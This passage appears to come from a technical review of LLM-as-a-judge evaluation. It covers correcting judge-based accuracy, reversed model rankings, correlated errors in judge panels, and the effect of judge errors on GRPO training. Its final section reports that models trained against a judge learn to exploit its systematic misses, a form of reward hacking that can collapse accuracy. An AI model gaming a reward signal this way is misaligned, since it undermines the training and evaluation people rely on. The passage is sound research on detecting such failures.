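A judge's rates measured on one model's answers can be reused in the Rogan–Gladen correction for another model only if the judge is equally good at judging both. Zhou and colleagues' results make that doubtful. Suppose a judge detects 68% of errors in a weak model's answers but only 17% in a stronger model's, and accepts 95% of correct answers from both. If the stronger model's pass rate is 92.6%, correcting it with the weak model's rates gives an accuracy of (0.926 − 0.32) ÷ 0.63, or 96%. The true accuracy is 80%, so the corrected score is further off than the uncorrected one.

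*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse a comparison between two models. The test compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on college-level maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw | Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | PPI++ |
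|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but both judges' raw scores favoured Qwen by more than ten points. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of rates increased Qwen's lead to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, and the 95% intervals included only leads for Qwen. With separate rates for each model, the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about three times the true size.

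With Mistral Large as judge, J was only 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear sign that the two models should not share rates. The difference was smaller in maths, at 0.40 and 0.52, and could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a confident but false lead for Qwen. Fiedler therefore treats similar J values as necessary for sharing rates, but not as proof that sharing them is safe.

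Rankings can be more robust than this when the models differ widely in ability. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B had a Scott's pi of only 0.66 as a judge, but it ranked nine models almost exactly as people did. Those models ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so a similar bias in scoring all of them would rarely change the order.

Fiedler suggests that anyone publishing judge-based scores should say whether the scores are raw or corrected, how many labelled answers the correction used, and whether those answers came from every model being compared. They should also report the detection rate, acceptance rate and J, with intervals, and say which sources of random variation the intervals cover. When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

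### Why panels of judges help less than expected

Letting several judges vote can also improve verdicts. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 90% of the time. But if the judges tend to fail on the same answers, extra votes add little.

The claim that nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes, which Gupta and Joshi cite, comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and six other models from seven developers in total. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the judges' errors. A formula from survey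 statistics converts this into a number of effective votes, just as it did for the eight answers to one problem:

effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Five are equivalent to about 1.95, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

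The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing judges from different developers made little difference, since Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair.

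These were language tasks, and some of the items were ambiguous even to people. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 independent votes, which suggests that ambiguity only partly explains why the judges' errors were correlated. Kohli found a similar figure, 1.99 votes, on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. The figure of two votes doesn't come from maths, so maths judges could have less correlated errors.

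*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also used RewardBench and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers, but only 0.07 between a leading judge and an open-weight one. Two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes at the first correlation and 1.9 at the second. Mixing the two kinds therefore looks promising, but a weaker judge's errors may differ only because it makes more of them. Kohli's panel also mixed proprietary and open-weight models, with much less success.

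Panels can still help if their members are set up to catch different errors. Naik and colleagues had success with voting over 12 different prompts, while Pandit and colleagues gained almost nothing from repeating one prompt. In either case, the panel's own detection and acceptance rates have to be estimated from human labels.

### Judge errors in training

J also matters when a judge's verdicts serve as rewards of 1 or 0. The average reward is then the acceptance rate for a correct answer and the miss rate for a wrong one. The difference between these averages is J, which would be 1 with a perfect judge.

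Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for GRPO, a common training method. GRPO samples several answers to each problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is then

J ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

For the judge that reports 92.6% when the true accuracy is 80%, this is 0.12 ÷ 0.26, or 0.46. A perfect judge would give 1 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5, so the imperfect one provides less than a fifth of the signal. If each answer has the same 92.6% chance of being accepted, the judge also accepts all eight answers in a group 54% of the time. When that happens, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that group.

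In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, the sign of J determines whether training helps. When J is positive, the trained model gives fewer and fewer wrong answers, and a lower J slows training without changing where it ends. When J is zero, the trained model doesn't improve, and when J is negative, it learns to prefer wrong answers. Their experiments on programming tasks showed the same reversal at zero.

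This result assumes enough training time and random errors, meaning that the judge passes every wrong answer with one fixed probability and every correct answer with another. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues' model scored 20.8 after training with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses. The effect of errors varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a set of MATH problems after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

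Real judges also make systematic errors, which depend on features of the answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added different kinds of error to a perfect checker of arithmetic answers, then trained small models with it. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false alarms did the same, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. With systematic misses, accuracy stopped improving well below its normal level in some runs and fell almost to zero in others. Models can learn to exploit a judge's misses, so a fault that is rare at the start of training may become common later. The error rate before training therefore did not predict the outcome.

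Wrong answer keys do lasting harm too, even though the model can't influence them. In a study by Zhu and Kang, described by Gupta and Joshi, the wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

A positive J is therefore not enough to make a judge safe for training. Gupta and Joshi also report that judges with 81% accuracy or less left a model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. If half of the test answers were wrong, 81% accuracy would mean a J of 0.62, well above the zero at which Rad and colleagues' theory predicts trouble.

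Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the judge's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. If the detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model improved, and the acceptance rate stayed at 95%, J would drop from 0.63 to 0.12. Rewards would keep rising as the judge accepted more answers, so only new human labels would reveal the drop.
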